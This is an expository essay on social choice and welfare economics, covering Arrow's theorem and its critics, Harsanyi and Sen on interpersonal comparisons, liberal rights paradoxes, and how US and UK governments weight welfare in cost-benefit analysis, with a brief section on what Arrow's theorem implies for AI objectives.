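Ian Little was among the early critics who rejected Arrow's question. In 1952 he agreed that a change in tastes might call for a new ranking of the possible states of society, but he saw no reason why the new ranking should resemble the old one in any particular way. He wrote, "We have, so to speak, a new world and a new order" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He was objecting to Arrow's independence condition, which ties the group's ranking under one set of preferences to its ranking under another. Without such ties, each set of preferences can have its own Bergson function, and Arrow's impossibility result no longer follows.

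Little's reply works well for a philosopher making one judgement about one society. It is less helpful to someone writing an objective for a thousand agents whose users change their minds every week, because the writer needs a rule in advance and would want it to behave predictably. But a rule can cover many sets of preferences without meeting Arrow's independence condition, as the Borda count does.

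Buchanan (1954), in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, went further and denied that society has a ranking to find. Voting and markets, he wrote, rest on a philosophy of individualism that "presumes no social utility". *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of the 1962 book he wrote with Gordon Tullock, asks whether the collectivity or the individual is the unit that makes decisions. An appendix to that book, *Marginal Notes on Reading Political Philosophy*, describes the state as a set of rules through which individuals act together. From this point of view, Condorcet's cycle is no paradox, because three people who disagree can each have orderly preferences without the group having them.

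Arrow's theorem rules out one kind of procedure for deriving a collective ranking. It does not prove that there is no will of the people, although *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2017), a post by a former colleague of Buchanan's, credits Arrow with proving this. Where everyone agrees about everything, the theorem's first four conditions require the group ranking to match the shared one.

Buchanan's argument is a good reason not to treat a welfare function as society's own opinion, but people can still write one. Once an engineer gives a machine an aggregate objective, a ranking of outcomes exists and has effects even if society doesn't hold it. In that case the ranking must be some particular person's. Bergson and Samuelson had likewise attributed the ranking to an observer, although they worried less about what would happen if that observer gained power.

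### One set of preferences at a time

Samuelson also denied that Arrow's theorem applied to Bergson's function. If three people rank three options and ties are allowed, each person has 13 possible rankings, which makes 13³ = 2,197 combinations. Arrow's procedure has to handle all of them consistently. Samuelson insisted in 1967 that Bergson needed only the one that people actually have.

In 1976 Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, and separately Robert Parks, tried to close this escape with *single-profile* theorems, which take people's actual preferences as fixed. Independence has no effect here, because there is no second set of preferences to compare with the first, so they replaced it with *neutrality*. If each person ranks x against y the same way they rank z against w, neutrality requires the group to do so too. If every possible pattern of preferences over three options appears somewhere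 among the available options, neutrality and weak Pareto again produce a dictator. Parks concluded that a Bergson function must either compare people's utilities or be dictatorial.

Samuelson answered in 1977 with an example in which Person 1 owns a box of 100 chocolates. Suppose it would be better to give one to Person 2. Person 1 prefers to keep it and Person 2 prefers to have it. They would disagree in the same way about transferring all 100, so neutrality requires the observer to favour that too. He wrote that one needn't be a strict egalitarian to be "speechless at this requirement". David Mayston had published a harsher example in 1974. If society should save one person from starving at a cost of £1 to another, neutrality implies that it should also let the second person starve to give the first an extra £1.

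These examples seriously weaken the case for neutrality, because it prevents the observer from considering how much anyone has. Neutrality isn't obviously right for politics either. Robert Pollak, who gave the single-profile theorem its clearest form in 1979, pointed out that if some jurors can choose a foreman over the objections of the rest, neutrality would also let them convict the defendant over those jurors' objections.

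The dictator in a single-profile theorem is also much weaker than the one in Arrow's. Arrow's dictator prevails whatever anyone prefers, whereas a single-profile dictator is only someone whose strict preferences match the group's ranking for the one set of preferences under study. She need not determine that ranking, much as a voter who always happens to support the winning party doesn't choose the government.

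Fleurbaey and Mongin reviewed the dispute in 2005 and sided with Samuelson, though they thought he had argued his case badly. Parks had assumed that the welfare function W stays fixed when people's utilities are relabelled, while Bergson and Samuelson had always said that W must change too. Kemp and Ng claimed at one stage that neutrality followed from using only individual rankings, but their eventual proof relied on an extra independence condition that the Bergson function doesn't have to meet. Samuelson weakened his own case by continuing to praise Arrow's independence condition, which the spreading step in Arrow's proof effectively turns into neutrality.

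They also separated two restrictions that Arrow's independence condition combines. The first prevents the group from using anything except each person's own ranking, and the second rules out information about third options. Dropping either is enough to avoid the dictator. Economists had mostly assumed that they had to drop the first and compare people's utilities, but the bread-and-wine function drops the second. By 1983 Arrow had come to agree on the main point, that the existence of Bergson functions was not in doubt.

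### Arrow's theorem and AI objectives

The theorem has since entered the debate over *AI alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (January 2026) argue that nobody can align an AI system with humanity's best interests because those interests don't form a coherent whole. They point to wars, colonialism and technologies that enrich a small minority at the expense of everyone else. They cite Arrow's theorem as the formal expression of the problem and conclude that any attempt to optimise for collective welfare "necessarily embeds contradictions, exclusions, and normative choices".

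They are right about the normative choices. The example with loaves and bottles required choosing a reference bundle and deciding to judge by the worst-off person. Exclusions are common too, since somebody has to decide whether future people or animals count, but that problem is separate from Arrow's, because he took the list of people as given.

The claim of "contradictions" doesn't follow. Given a set of utilities, the sum, the product and the minimum each rank every outcome without cycles, because each gives every outcome a single number. A critic may think any of these rankings unjust, and the rankings differ, but each is consistent. Arrow's theorem would apply to an AI objective that used only people's rankings, ignored third options when comparing two, and had to handle every possible combination of preferences. Sornette and colleagues mention "some general conditions" but don't examine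 whether a welfare objective for AI would have to meet them.

Arrow's theorem concerns what a procedure would do across all possible preferences, including those of a group that happens to agree, so it can't show that people's interests actually conflict. The evidence for that conflict comes from history and doesn't depend on the theorem.

Sornette and colleagues accept that life expectancy and material productivity have improved, and that aggregate welfare can rise without an agreed welfare function. They attribute these gains to technology and to institutions that let people live together despite their disagreements. Their main fear is that advanced AI will speed up decisions and link separate parts of society more tightly, leaving less time to manage those disagreements, and that aggregate welfare may fall as a result. This worry is plausible and doesn't depend on the theorem, but it does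 require some standard for judging whether welfare has risen or fallen. A rough standard may be enough, since hardly anyone thinks a shorter life expectancy would be an improvement, but a designer could also give a machine a rough standard.

### Adding intensities

Arrow used only rankings because he thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. Having people also report how strongly they feel would not be enough to avoid his theorem. Suppose Ann prefers A to B by 3 points and Ben prefers B to A by 1. If their scales have no common unit, we could just as well record Ben's preference as 10 points. A procedure that has to give the same answer on either scale, and may consider only A and B, can use only the fact that Ann prefers A and Ben prefers B. Arrow allowed only that information, so his theorem still applies.

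If Ann's 3 points and Ben's 1 point are on a common scale, the group can add them up and choose A without a dictator. John Harsanyi and Amartya Sen later explored this approach. The other approach keeps each person's scale separate but lets the procedure consider a third option, as the product rule does with its benchmark.

The data a designer collects therefore matter. Arrow's result applies to a designer who records only which of two options each person prefers and judges each pair separately. One way around it, which also appears in work on AI training, is to pick a person by lot and follow her ranking. A designer who wants to add up gains and losses needs a common scale from a source other than people's separate reports.

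## Comparing people's welfare: Harsanyi, Sen and the choice of weights from 1955

Arrow refused to add up people's utilities because he saw no common scale for them. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived a sum of utilities from premises about how people and groups rank gambles. His paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* opens with Bergson's welfare function, whose form each observer may choose according to her own ethical or political values. Harsanyi's theorem shows that an observer who accepts his premises must use a weighted sum, which leaves her only the weights to choose.

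### From gambles to a sum

Harsanyi relied on *expected utility theory*, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates the theory with a choice between fruits. Suppose Ann likes bananas best and coconuts least, and we give a banana a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. The utility of a gamble is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. So if Ann is indifferent between getting an apple for sure and a 60% chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise), her utility for an apple is 0.6. Economists call these numbers *von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities*, after the theory's founders. They are cardinal, but Ann's scale doesn't compare her utility with anyone else's.

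The theorem has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of gambles follows expected utility theory.
- The group's ranking of gambles follows it too.
- If two gambles are equally good for everyone, the group ranks them equally. If one is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, the group ranks it higher.

It follows that the group's utility is W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b, where each a is a positive weight and b is a constant that never affects a choice. In Mongin's (1994) version, W is the utility of a "social planner" or "moral observer", so the ranking is that person's.

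To see where the sum comes from, suppose Ben also likes bananas best and coconuts least, and his utility for a strawberry is 0.8. On the group's scale, bananas for both score 1 and coconuts for both score 0. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Ben a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Ben a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Ben a strawberry. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so neither prefers one to the other, and the group must rank them equally. Each toss is worth the average of its two outcomes, and coconuts for both score 0. An apple for Ann and a strawberry for Ben must therefore score the same as Ann's apple and Ben's strawberry added together, each scored with a coconut for the other person.

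When Ben gets a coconut whatever happens, the group's ranking must follow Ann's. Giving Ann an apple is then worth 0.6w to the group, where w is the value to the group of giving her a banana and Ben a coconut. Likewise, giving Ben a strawberry is worth 0.8v, where v is the value of giving him the banana and Ann the coconut. The total is 0.6w + 0.8v.

### Where the weights come from

In this example the premises require w and v to be positive and add up to 1, but don't fix either number. If one observer sets both at 0.5, the apple and the strawberry together score 0.7, which is more than the 0.5 for giving Ann a banana and Ben a coconut. If another observer sets w at 0.7 and v at 0.3, the apple and strawberry score 0.66 and the banana and coconut score 0.7, so Ben gets the coconut. Both observers satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises and use the same facts about what Ann and Ben like, but they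 disagree about how good it is to put Ann at the top of her scale and Ben at the bottom of his.

An observer can remove the weights from the formula by stretching one person's welfare scale and shrinking the other's. The result looks like an unweighted sum, but the observer has made the same judgement in choosing the units.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk obtain a common scale, and with it equal weights, by adding a principle of impartiality, under which an outcome becomes neither better nor worse if Ann and Ben swap levels of well-being. The principle is attractive, but applying it requires knowing when Ann in one outcome is as well off as Ben in another. Harsanyi thought that a rational and impartial person must act "as if" he made such comparisons, even without enough facts to make them objectively. The philosopher John Broome has argued that the theorem presupposes comparisons between people,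 while Richard Jeffrey has argued that one can derive them from a group ranking already judged fair. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with a third view, that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies such comparisons. On all of these views, a planner needs more than the three premises to compare Ann with Ben.

The premises are also open to dispute. In 1967 Peter Diamond questioned whether a group's ranking should follow expected utility theory. Suppose two patients need the only dose of a medicine, and giving it to either would be equally good. Expected utility theory then implies that tossing a coin is no better than handing the dose to one of them, though many people would think the toss fairer. A defender can reply that having had a fair chance is part of the outcome. The third premise is doubtful when people hold mistaken beliefs. Two neighbours may both welcome a bet on next week's weather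 because each is sure of winning, but their agreement is poor evidence that the bet is good for both.

### Are these utilities welfare?

Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it justified utilitarianism. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe how people rank gambles, and Sen saw no reason to assume that they also measure how well people's lives go.

Suppose we can measure well-being directly and everyone's utility is its square root. In the first outcome, two people have 5 units of well-being each. In the second, one person has 10 and the other has none. Total well-being is the same in both, but total utility is about 4.5 in the first and 3.2 in the second, so an observer who adds utilities prefers the equal split. She meets all of Harsanyi's premises, but she is a *prioritarian* rather than a utilitarian, because she gives extra importance to gains for the worse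 off. John Weymark added that using expected utilities is itself a convention. Other numbers represent the same rankings equally well, and with those numbers the group's formula may no longer be a simple sum.

Harsanyi replied that if Sen maximised a sum of these utilities while refusing to call them welfare, he would be a utilitarian engaged in a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks this fails to answer Sen but that Harsanyi had a good answer available. Before decision theory, she argues, "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning, just as calling one box "twice the size" of another could mean that it is twice as long or has twice the volume. In her view, Harsanyi was therefore entitled to pick a measure and see what followed from it.

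In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (2015), Fleurbaey and Mongin tried to answer Sen on his own terms. They imagine a utilitarian who already has a measure of well-being and ranks riskless outcomes by its sum. They assume she can extend this ranking to gambles while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. The theorem then gives her a second formula for the same ranking, a weighted sum of gamble utilities. If people's well-being can vary independently, the two sums can agree everywhere only if each person's gamble utility rises in a straight line with their well-being. The square-root example fails this test because its two outcomes have the same total well-being but different total utility.

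This answer depends heavily on the assumption about gambles. Someone who prefers a certain 5 units of well-being to an even chance of 10 or nothing is just cautious. If everyone is cautious in this way, a utilitarian cannot both respect their unanimous preferences about gambles and rank outcomes by total well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin say they know of no utilitarian who would reject their assumption as irrelevant, but Sen could treat the conflict as evidence for his side. Fleurbaey and Mongin also concede that their argument allows the weights to be unequal. Weymark had acknowledged ten years earlier, in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), that he and Sen had ignored a relevant feature of expected utility theory, though he did not think it vindicated Harsanyi.

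The dispute matters in practice because an engineer who infers utilities from people's choices under risk and adds them up builds those people's caution about risk into the group's attitude to inequality, without considering inequality itself.

### What a planner may compare

In 1970 Sen proposed starting from everyone's full utility numbers and then deciding which features of the numbers are meaningful. To test a rule for ranking outcomes, we change the numbers in every way that preserves those features. If any such change alters the ranking, the rule depends on information that the planner does not have. For instance, if the planner can compare people's gains but not their levels of utility, adding 10 to Ann's utility from every outcome must not change the group's ranking.

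The table applies this test to four kinds of rule. *Leximin* is the minimum rule with a tie-break. If the worst-off people are equally badly off, it compares the next worst off, and so on.

| What the planner can compare | Dictatorship | Minimum or leximin | Sum | Product of gains over a benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only each person's own ranking | Yes | No | No | No |
| Also the sizes of one person's own gains | Yes | No | No | Yes |
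| Levels: who is worse off | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Units: who gains more | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both levels and units | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every kind of information allows dictatorship, because it uses only one person's ranking. The product rule needs no comparisons between people because it uses a benchmark, and so it violates Arrow's independence condition. The table shows which rules each kind of information allows, often more than one. Comparisons of welfare levels also allow a rule that ranks outcomes by the best-off person's welfare, so choosing to rank them by the worst-off person's takes a further judgement about fairness. Comparisons of units allow a sum with any positive weights. The weights must be equal only if the planner also requires anonymity, which means the ranking can't depend on who is who.

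In the earlier example, the three people's utilities were 10, 10 and 1 under X, 9, 6 and 4 under Y, and 5 each under Z. If the planner knows only their rankings, making either of the first two people dictator leads to X and making the third dictator leads to Z, so no dictator would choose Y. A planner who can compare utility levels between people can maximise the minimum, which favours Z, and one who can compare units can maximise the sum, which favours X. A planner who can compare both can also score each option by giving weight γ to the worst-off person's utility and the remaining weight to the group average. X wins if γ is below about 0.18, Z wins if it is above about 0.57, and Y wins in between. The planner with the most information therefore has the most rules to choose from, and needs a reason for choosing one.

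She also needs a source for the comparisons. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, describe a preparatory stage in which an observer selects comparable utilities for everyone, and warn that "thoroughly rational observers can be in total disagreement" about this. One proposed method is to count how many steps of preference a person can distinguish. d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, repeats a counterexample from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. Two voters disagree about two candidates and also rank 98 others who aren't available. The first voter sorts all the candidates into those for and those against a single cause, so only one step separates her favourite from the rival. The second ranks all 98 others between the two, which makes 99 steps. Counting steps would favour the second voter's choice, though he may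 only draw finer distinctions rather than care more about the result.

In another approach, an observer says whether she would rather be Ann under one plan or Ben under another. Observers may disagree, and combining their answers raises Arrow's problem again. Elisha Pazner showed in 1979 that conditions like Arrow's then produce a dictatorial observer, whose comparisons prevail over everyone else's. This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes that comparisons between people will remove the need for someone to define welfare. It matters less when the comparison is easy, since almost any observer would rather be well fed than starving, whatever her other tastes.

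### Sharing water between farms

Shilov and colleagues turn Sen's approach into a procedure for engineers. The designer first decides how far people's costs or benefits can be compared, then chooses a formula that this comparability allows, and then optimises. The first step may depend on what she can measure, but it can also be a deliberate political decision. She can also start from the formula she wants. If she wants to maximise the sum, she has to collect the information that would justify adding people's costs or benefits together.

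One of their cases is irrigation. Farms grow different crops on different soils, so a regulator can tell that each farm benefits from more water but can't compare the benefits. Shilov and colleagues write that when utilities are not comparable, no rule meets their two basic conditions, respect for unanimity and independence. Dictatorship does meet both, but it would be an unreasonable way to share water. Shilov and colleagues relax independence, take "no water" as the benchmark and use the product of the farms' gains over it.

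In a simplified model, farm i gets an amount of water xᵢ, each unit of which is worth qᵢ to it, and holds water rights cᵢ. The regulator chooses the amounts that maximise

(q₁x₁)^c₁ × (q₂x₂)^c₂ × … × (qₙxₙ)^cₙ.

The best solution gives every farm a share of the water equal to its share of the rights. If three farms hold one, two and three rights and there are 600 units of water, they get 100, 200 and 300. The values q have no effect, because changing anyone's scale does not change which division maximises the product. A farmer therefore gains nothing by exaggerating how much he needs the water. Maximising the unweighted sum of qᵢxᵢ would instead send all the water to the farm that got, or claimed to get, the most from each unit.

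Many places already allocate water in proportion to rights, and the model gives a reason to do so when nobody can compare the farms. But the water rights are the weights, so whoever distributed the rights has already decided how the water is divided. Shilov and colleagues also leave each farm's upfront costs for the season out of the benchmark, partly because farmers may not disclose them. If the regulator subtracted those costs from each farm's benefit before multiplying, a farm with higher costs would get more water, and farmers would have a reason to overstate their costs.

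### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected on moral grounds to summing people's welfare. One person may sensibly put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid months of toothache, because the person who suffers also benefits. Rawls argued that utilitarians apply the same reasoning to a whole society, as if its members were one person. But if Ben bears the pain and Ann gets the relief, nothing has made up for Ben's loss.

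Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that Harsanyi's theorem ties the right attitude to risk within one life to the right attitude to inequality between lives. Rawls objected to this connection, which the theorem makes unusually exact. Under the theorem, if Ann can reasonably accept a small chance of a bad outcome for a large chance of a good one, it is equally reasonable for a society to give a few people the bad outcome and everyone else the good one.

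Harsanyi and Rawls both imagined someone choosing a society without knowing who she would be in it. Harsanyi assumed she had an equal chance of being anyone. She can then expect an average of 7 in X, 6.3 in Y and 5 in Z, so she picks X, where one person in three has almost nothing. Rawls thought she should pick the society whose worst-off person does best, which is Z.

Utilitarians have a reasonable answer to the charge that they merge people together. Harsanyi's third premise is itself individualist, since it bases the group's ranking only on what is good for individuals and leaves out what he called "the separate interests of a superindividual state". Any policy that helps some people and harms others has to weigh their interests somehow. The minimum rule can also be harsh, since it ranks an outcome where three people have 5 each above one where two have 100 and the third has 4.9.

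Rawls's objection is therefore more convincing against unlimited trade-offs than against any weighing of gains and losses. He also gave basic liberties priority over economic gains, so he did not rely on the minimum alone. This raises the question of whether a group can protect such liberties and still maximise welfare.

### Two readers and one book

Sen took up this conflict in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). His examples of personal choices include whether to have pink or white walls and whether to sleep on one's back or belly. A liberal would leave these choices to the person concerned, even if most people wanted to interfere. Sen required only that at least two people each have one pair of options on which their own preference settles the group's ranking. He proved that no procedure can guarantee this, respect unanimous preferences and identify a best option for every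 possible set of preferences.

He illustrated the conflict with a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, whom later writers call Prude and Lewd.

- Prude would most like nobody to read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it.
- Lewd would most like Prude to read it, for the pleasure of corrupting him. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than see it go unread.

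If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, only Prude's reading is at stake, so his preference should decide and nobody reads it. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd should decide, so he reads it. But both of them prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. The group therefore ranks no reading above Prude's reading, Prude's reading above Lewd's, and Lewd's reading above no reading. Econlib sets out this cycle, in which every option has another ranked above it.

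A summary quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) calls Prude's reading the book their "joint first preference". This overstates their agreement, because Prude would rather nobody read it. They agree only that it is better for Prude to read it than for Lewd to, which is enough to produce Sen's paradox.

Suppose Prude's utility is 3 if nobody reads the book, 2 if he reads it himself and 0 if Lewd reads it, while Lewd's is 3 if Prude reads it, 2 if Lewd reads it himself and 0 if nobody does. The sum, the product and the minimum of their utilities are all highest if Prude reads the book, which he doesn't want to do. If each man decides for himself, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, and both are less satisfied than if Prude had read it. A welfare rule that respects unanimity cannot recommend that result, so any system that always enforces such a rule has to intrude on somebody's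 private choice. This is a form of control over actions, even if there is no tyrant, everyone agrees about the objective and the system gives them all equal weight.

The paradox depends on each man caring more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself. Such preferences may be uncommon with novels, but people often have strong views about their neighbours' religion or sex lives. A planner could refuse to count preferences about other people's private affairs, much as Harsanyi later proposed excluding preferences based on malice or envy. This removes the conflict in the example, because the only preferences left are Prude's not to read the book and Lewd's to read it. But someone would have to decide which affairs are private, and so would still have control over the objective.

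### Nozick's and Gibbard's replies

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that Sen was wrong to treat rights as determining how society ranks options. In Nozick's view, a right lets its holder settle some feature of the world, and the group may rank only the options that remain. Prude rules out reading the book himself and Lewd rules out leaving it unread, so Lewd reads it. There is no cycle because the group has no decision left to make. But both men would prefer another outcome, so Nozick's solution limits the principle of unanimity and does not reconcile it with liberty.

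Allan Gibbard, also in 1974, gave a different reason for doubting that rights belong in a ranking. Suppose Ann wants her walls to match Ben's, Ben wants his to differ from hers, and each has the final say over their own. If both houses are white, Ben prefers to paint his pink. Ann then prefers pink too, which makes Ben prefer white again, and then Ann does as well. In practice, Ann and Ben each paint their walls and live with the result. But a ranking that gives each of them the final say places every combination of colours below another one, even if it isn't required to respect unanimous preferences.

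Gibbard's solution was to let people waive their rights. Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, calls such rights "alienable" and reports that they are consistent with Sen's other conditions. If Prude uses his right not to read the book, Lewd will use his own right to read it, which Prude likes even less than reading it himself. Prude therefore has a reason to waive his right and read the book, which is also what Lewd wants most.

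This works well if Prude and Lewd make a bargain and keep it. But once Lewd has stayed away from the book, Prude would be happier leaving it unopened, and checking that he reads it would take a good deal of surveillance. Under Gibbard's rule, people's preferences also determine when a right lapses, so a planner who knew those preferences could set Prude's right aside without asking him. A liberal would want Prude to decide for himself, and to be free to refuse even a bargain that a planner had correctly calculated to be in his favour.

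## How governments put numbers on welfare

Prude's and Lewd's preferences were given in the story, but officials who want to choose policies by their effect on welfare have to decide which facts to look for and then find them for millions of people. Governments usually settle these questions in manuals for their own analysts, and the choice of an exponent in a manual's formula can decide whether a pollution rule goes ahead.

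### What counts as being well off

There are three main accounts of welfare. On a *preference* account, people are better off when they get more of what they want. On an *experience* account, welfare depends on how people's lives feel to them, which officials usually approximate by asking how happy or satisfied they are. On an *objective list* account, some things, such as health and education, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Sen's *capability* approach is close to this, but defines welfare in terms of what people are able to do and be.

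Suppose Dina left school at nine because her family thought girls didn't need it. She is now thirty and can't read. The government offers free evening classes, but she doesn't want them, and she rates her life at 8 out of 10. Officials who measure welfare by her preferences or her rating would conclude that the classes do nothing for her, while officials who use a list of goods that includes literacy would conclude that she is badly off and the classes would help.

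Philosophers call preferences like Dina's *adaptive* because she has come to want only what she could get. If officials accept such preferences at face value, a society seems to owe a girl less the more it lowers her expectations. But officials who override them are deciding what makes Dina's life go well without ever having met her.

Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, favour the preference account out of respect for autonomy, but they would "launder" preferences first. A laundered preference is what someone would want if she were well informed and consistent. Dina might want the classes if she knew what reading was like, and then her laundered preference would favour them. Adler and Decancq take no position on the details, so the analyst has to decide how much information is enough.

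### Turning lives into comparable numbers

Adler and Decancq describe a person's life by a list of attributes, such as income, health and leisure, and her preferences about them. Two people with the same attributes and preferences are equally well off. If two people share the same preferences but have different attributes, the one whose attributes they both prefer is better off. A planner who ranked them the other way round would be substituting her own judgement for theirs.

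Comparing people who want different things is harder. One solution, the *equivalence approach*, converts each person's life into a standard life that they consider equally good. Suppose Ann and Ben each earn $30,000 and have equally bad backs. Ann would give up $10,000 a year for a cure, and Ben would give up $2,000. Ann therefore considers her life as good as one in full health on $20,000, and Ben considers his as good as one in full health on $28,000. By this measure Ann is worse off, which seems right, since her back bothers her more.

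But full health is only one possible standard. If the analyst uses a bad back as the standard instead, both have the equivalent of $30,000 and are equally well off. Choosing a reference bundle of bread and wine raises the same difficulty. Full health is the more natural standard here, but the right standard for housework or city noise is less obvious. Analysts also have to choose which attributes to include, and Adler and Decancq say nobody has worked out rigorously how to balance accuracy against convenience in making that choice.

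### Adding up money

Most official analysis uses a simpler method, *cost-benefit analysis*. Analysts estimate how much each person would pay to get a policy, or to avoid it, and add up the amounts. The usual justification is a test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes the *Kaldor-Hicks test* if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. Barone's ministry had used much the same calculation.

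If the winners do compensate the losers, nobody loses and the change is a Pareto improvement, but otherwise the losers are worse off. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, calls these imagined payments "fictional redistributions". He discusses a review of criminal-justice policy by Domínguez-Rivera and Raphael, who accept that people with more money can pay more for the same benefit. A cost-benefit analysis can therefore recommend moving police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a rich one. Domínguez-Rivera and Raphael still want cost-benefit analysis to be a principal input to policy, with a separate study of fairness. That is reasonable if the government acts on both, but it leaves open how much efficiency to give up for a given gain in fairness.

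Adding up dollars looks neutral because each dollar counts equally, whoever gains or loses it. But $100 may be a week's food for one family and a forgettable lunch for another. A *distributional weight* corrects for this by multiplying each person's gains and losses by a number that falls as income rises:

weight = (median income / own income)^e

The exponent e measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If e is 0, an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone. If e is 1, a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everyone. The formula assumes that everyone gets utility from income in the same way and that the planner adds up their utilities, so it supplies the weights that Harsanyi's theorem left open.

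| Income | e = 0 | e = 1 | e = 1.3 | e = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the median | 1 | 2 | 2.46 | 2.64 |
| The median | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the median | 1 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Five times the median | 1 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Suppose a programme gives $100 to someone on half the median income, at a cost of $200 to someone on the median income. In plain dollars it loses $100. With e at 1.4 the gain counts as $264, so the programme passes by $64, and it would pass with any e above 1. If the cost were $250, the programme would still pass at 1.4 but fail at 1.3, where the gain counts as $246.

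If an extra dollar is worth 2.64 times as much to the poorer person in the table as to the median earner, then adding up unweighted dollars counts each unit of her utility about 38% as much as the median earner's. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) defends weights because they make a dollar of measured impact represent the same amount of welfare for everyone.

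### Circular A-4

Circular A-4, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets out how US federal agencies should analyse regulations. OMB first issued it in 2003 and published a draft revision in April 2023. Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that OMB kept the recommendations on distributional weights after a public consultation. The final version, published on 9 November 2023, gives 1.4 as a reasonable estimate of e, the income elasticity of marginal utility.

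Agencies didn't have to use the weights. Those that did could make the weighted figure their main estimate or a supplementary one, but OMB asked them to publish the unweighted figure as well. It also warned them not to make the weighted figure the main one if it was less informative, which could easily happen if an agency didn't know who would bear the costs. For example, when a factory has to fit a filter, the owners may raise prices, hold down wages or accept lower profits, and the weighted total depends on which they do.

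Income weighting also predated the revision. Richer people would pay more for a small reduction in their risk of death, but American agencies normally value that reduction at the same amount for everyone. OMB regarded this uniform value as already including an income weight, and told agencies not to add another.

Critics objected to the formula's apparent precision. In a comment on the draft for the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), Sullivan argued that policymakers would think they were making a scientific decision when "the value judgment is buried in the numbers". This is a fair warning about setting e at 1.4, since small changes in e can reverse a close decision. It is a weaker argument for using plain dollars, which also give everyone a weight, in this case 1. OMB itself made this point, saying it was inaccurate to call the traditional method unweighted. Publishing the results of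 both methods at least lets readers see when the answer depends on the weights.

Weighting can also be criticised on economic grounds, because a direct payment can sometimes leave both rich and poor better off. Suppose a flood barrier can protect either a richer household, on twice the median income, from $400,000 of damage, or a poorer one, on half the median, from $100,000. With e at 1.4, the richer household's benefit counts as about 152,000 and the poorer one's as 264,000, so the weighted analysis favours protecting the poorer household. But if the government protected the richer household and made it pay the poorer one $200,000, both would be better off than if the barrier protected the poorer household. Economists who reason this way would, like Barone, leave redistribution to direct transfers such as taxes and benefits. However, taxes discourage people from earning, and an agency that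 decides where to put a flood barrier usually can't order the payment.

The new weights had little time to take effect. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, agencies had to follow the revised Circular for proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and for most final rules from 1 January 2025. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (Dudley, 2025) reports that OMB did so in February. In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) revoked the 2023 version of a companion circular on federal programmes, which contained the same weights, and reinstated the 1992 version.

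The president's order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), mainly concerns the cost of regulation and contains no argument about e or weights. Agencies must identify at least ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one, and the total added cost of new regulations in fiscal year 2025 had to be significantly below zero. That limit applies only to costs, so meeting it is a different objective from maximising net benefits, weighted or unweighted.

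Beales had anticipated something like this in a June 2023 comment for the GW Regulatory Studies Center, where he predicted that hiding policy judgements in technical choices would lead to "repeated revisions to the A4 as the political winds blow". The episode is a clear case of control over amendment, because OMB can, without a vote in Congress, change the formula used by thousands of analysts in dozens of agencies. The same power lets a newly elected government undo its predecessor's judgement, which is an advantage for anyone who thinks voters should have some say in that judgement.

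### Pounds and life satisfaction

The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the manual for appraising public spending from Britain's finance ministry, HM Treasury, includes distributional weights of the same form, with e set at 1.3. With that exponent, the programme costing $200 still passes but the one costing $250 fails. A British analyst and an American one following the 2023 Circular could therefore disagree about the same project only because they use different exponents.

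The Treasury has gone further than OMB in measuring welfare by what people report about their lives. Its 2021 guidance on wellbeing uses a unit called the *WELLBY*, which is one point of life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. The Treasury values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. If a befriending scheme raises ten lonely people's life satisfaction by half a point for two years, it produces ten WELLBYs, worth £130,000.

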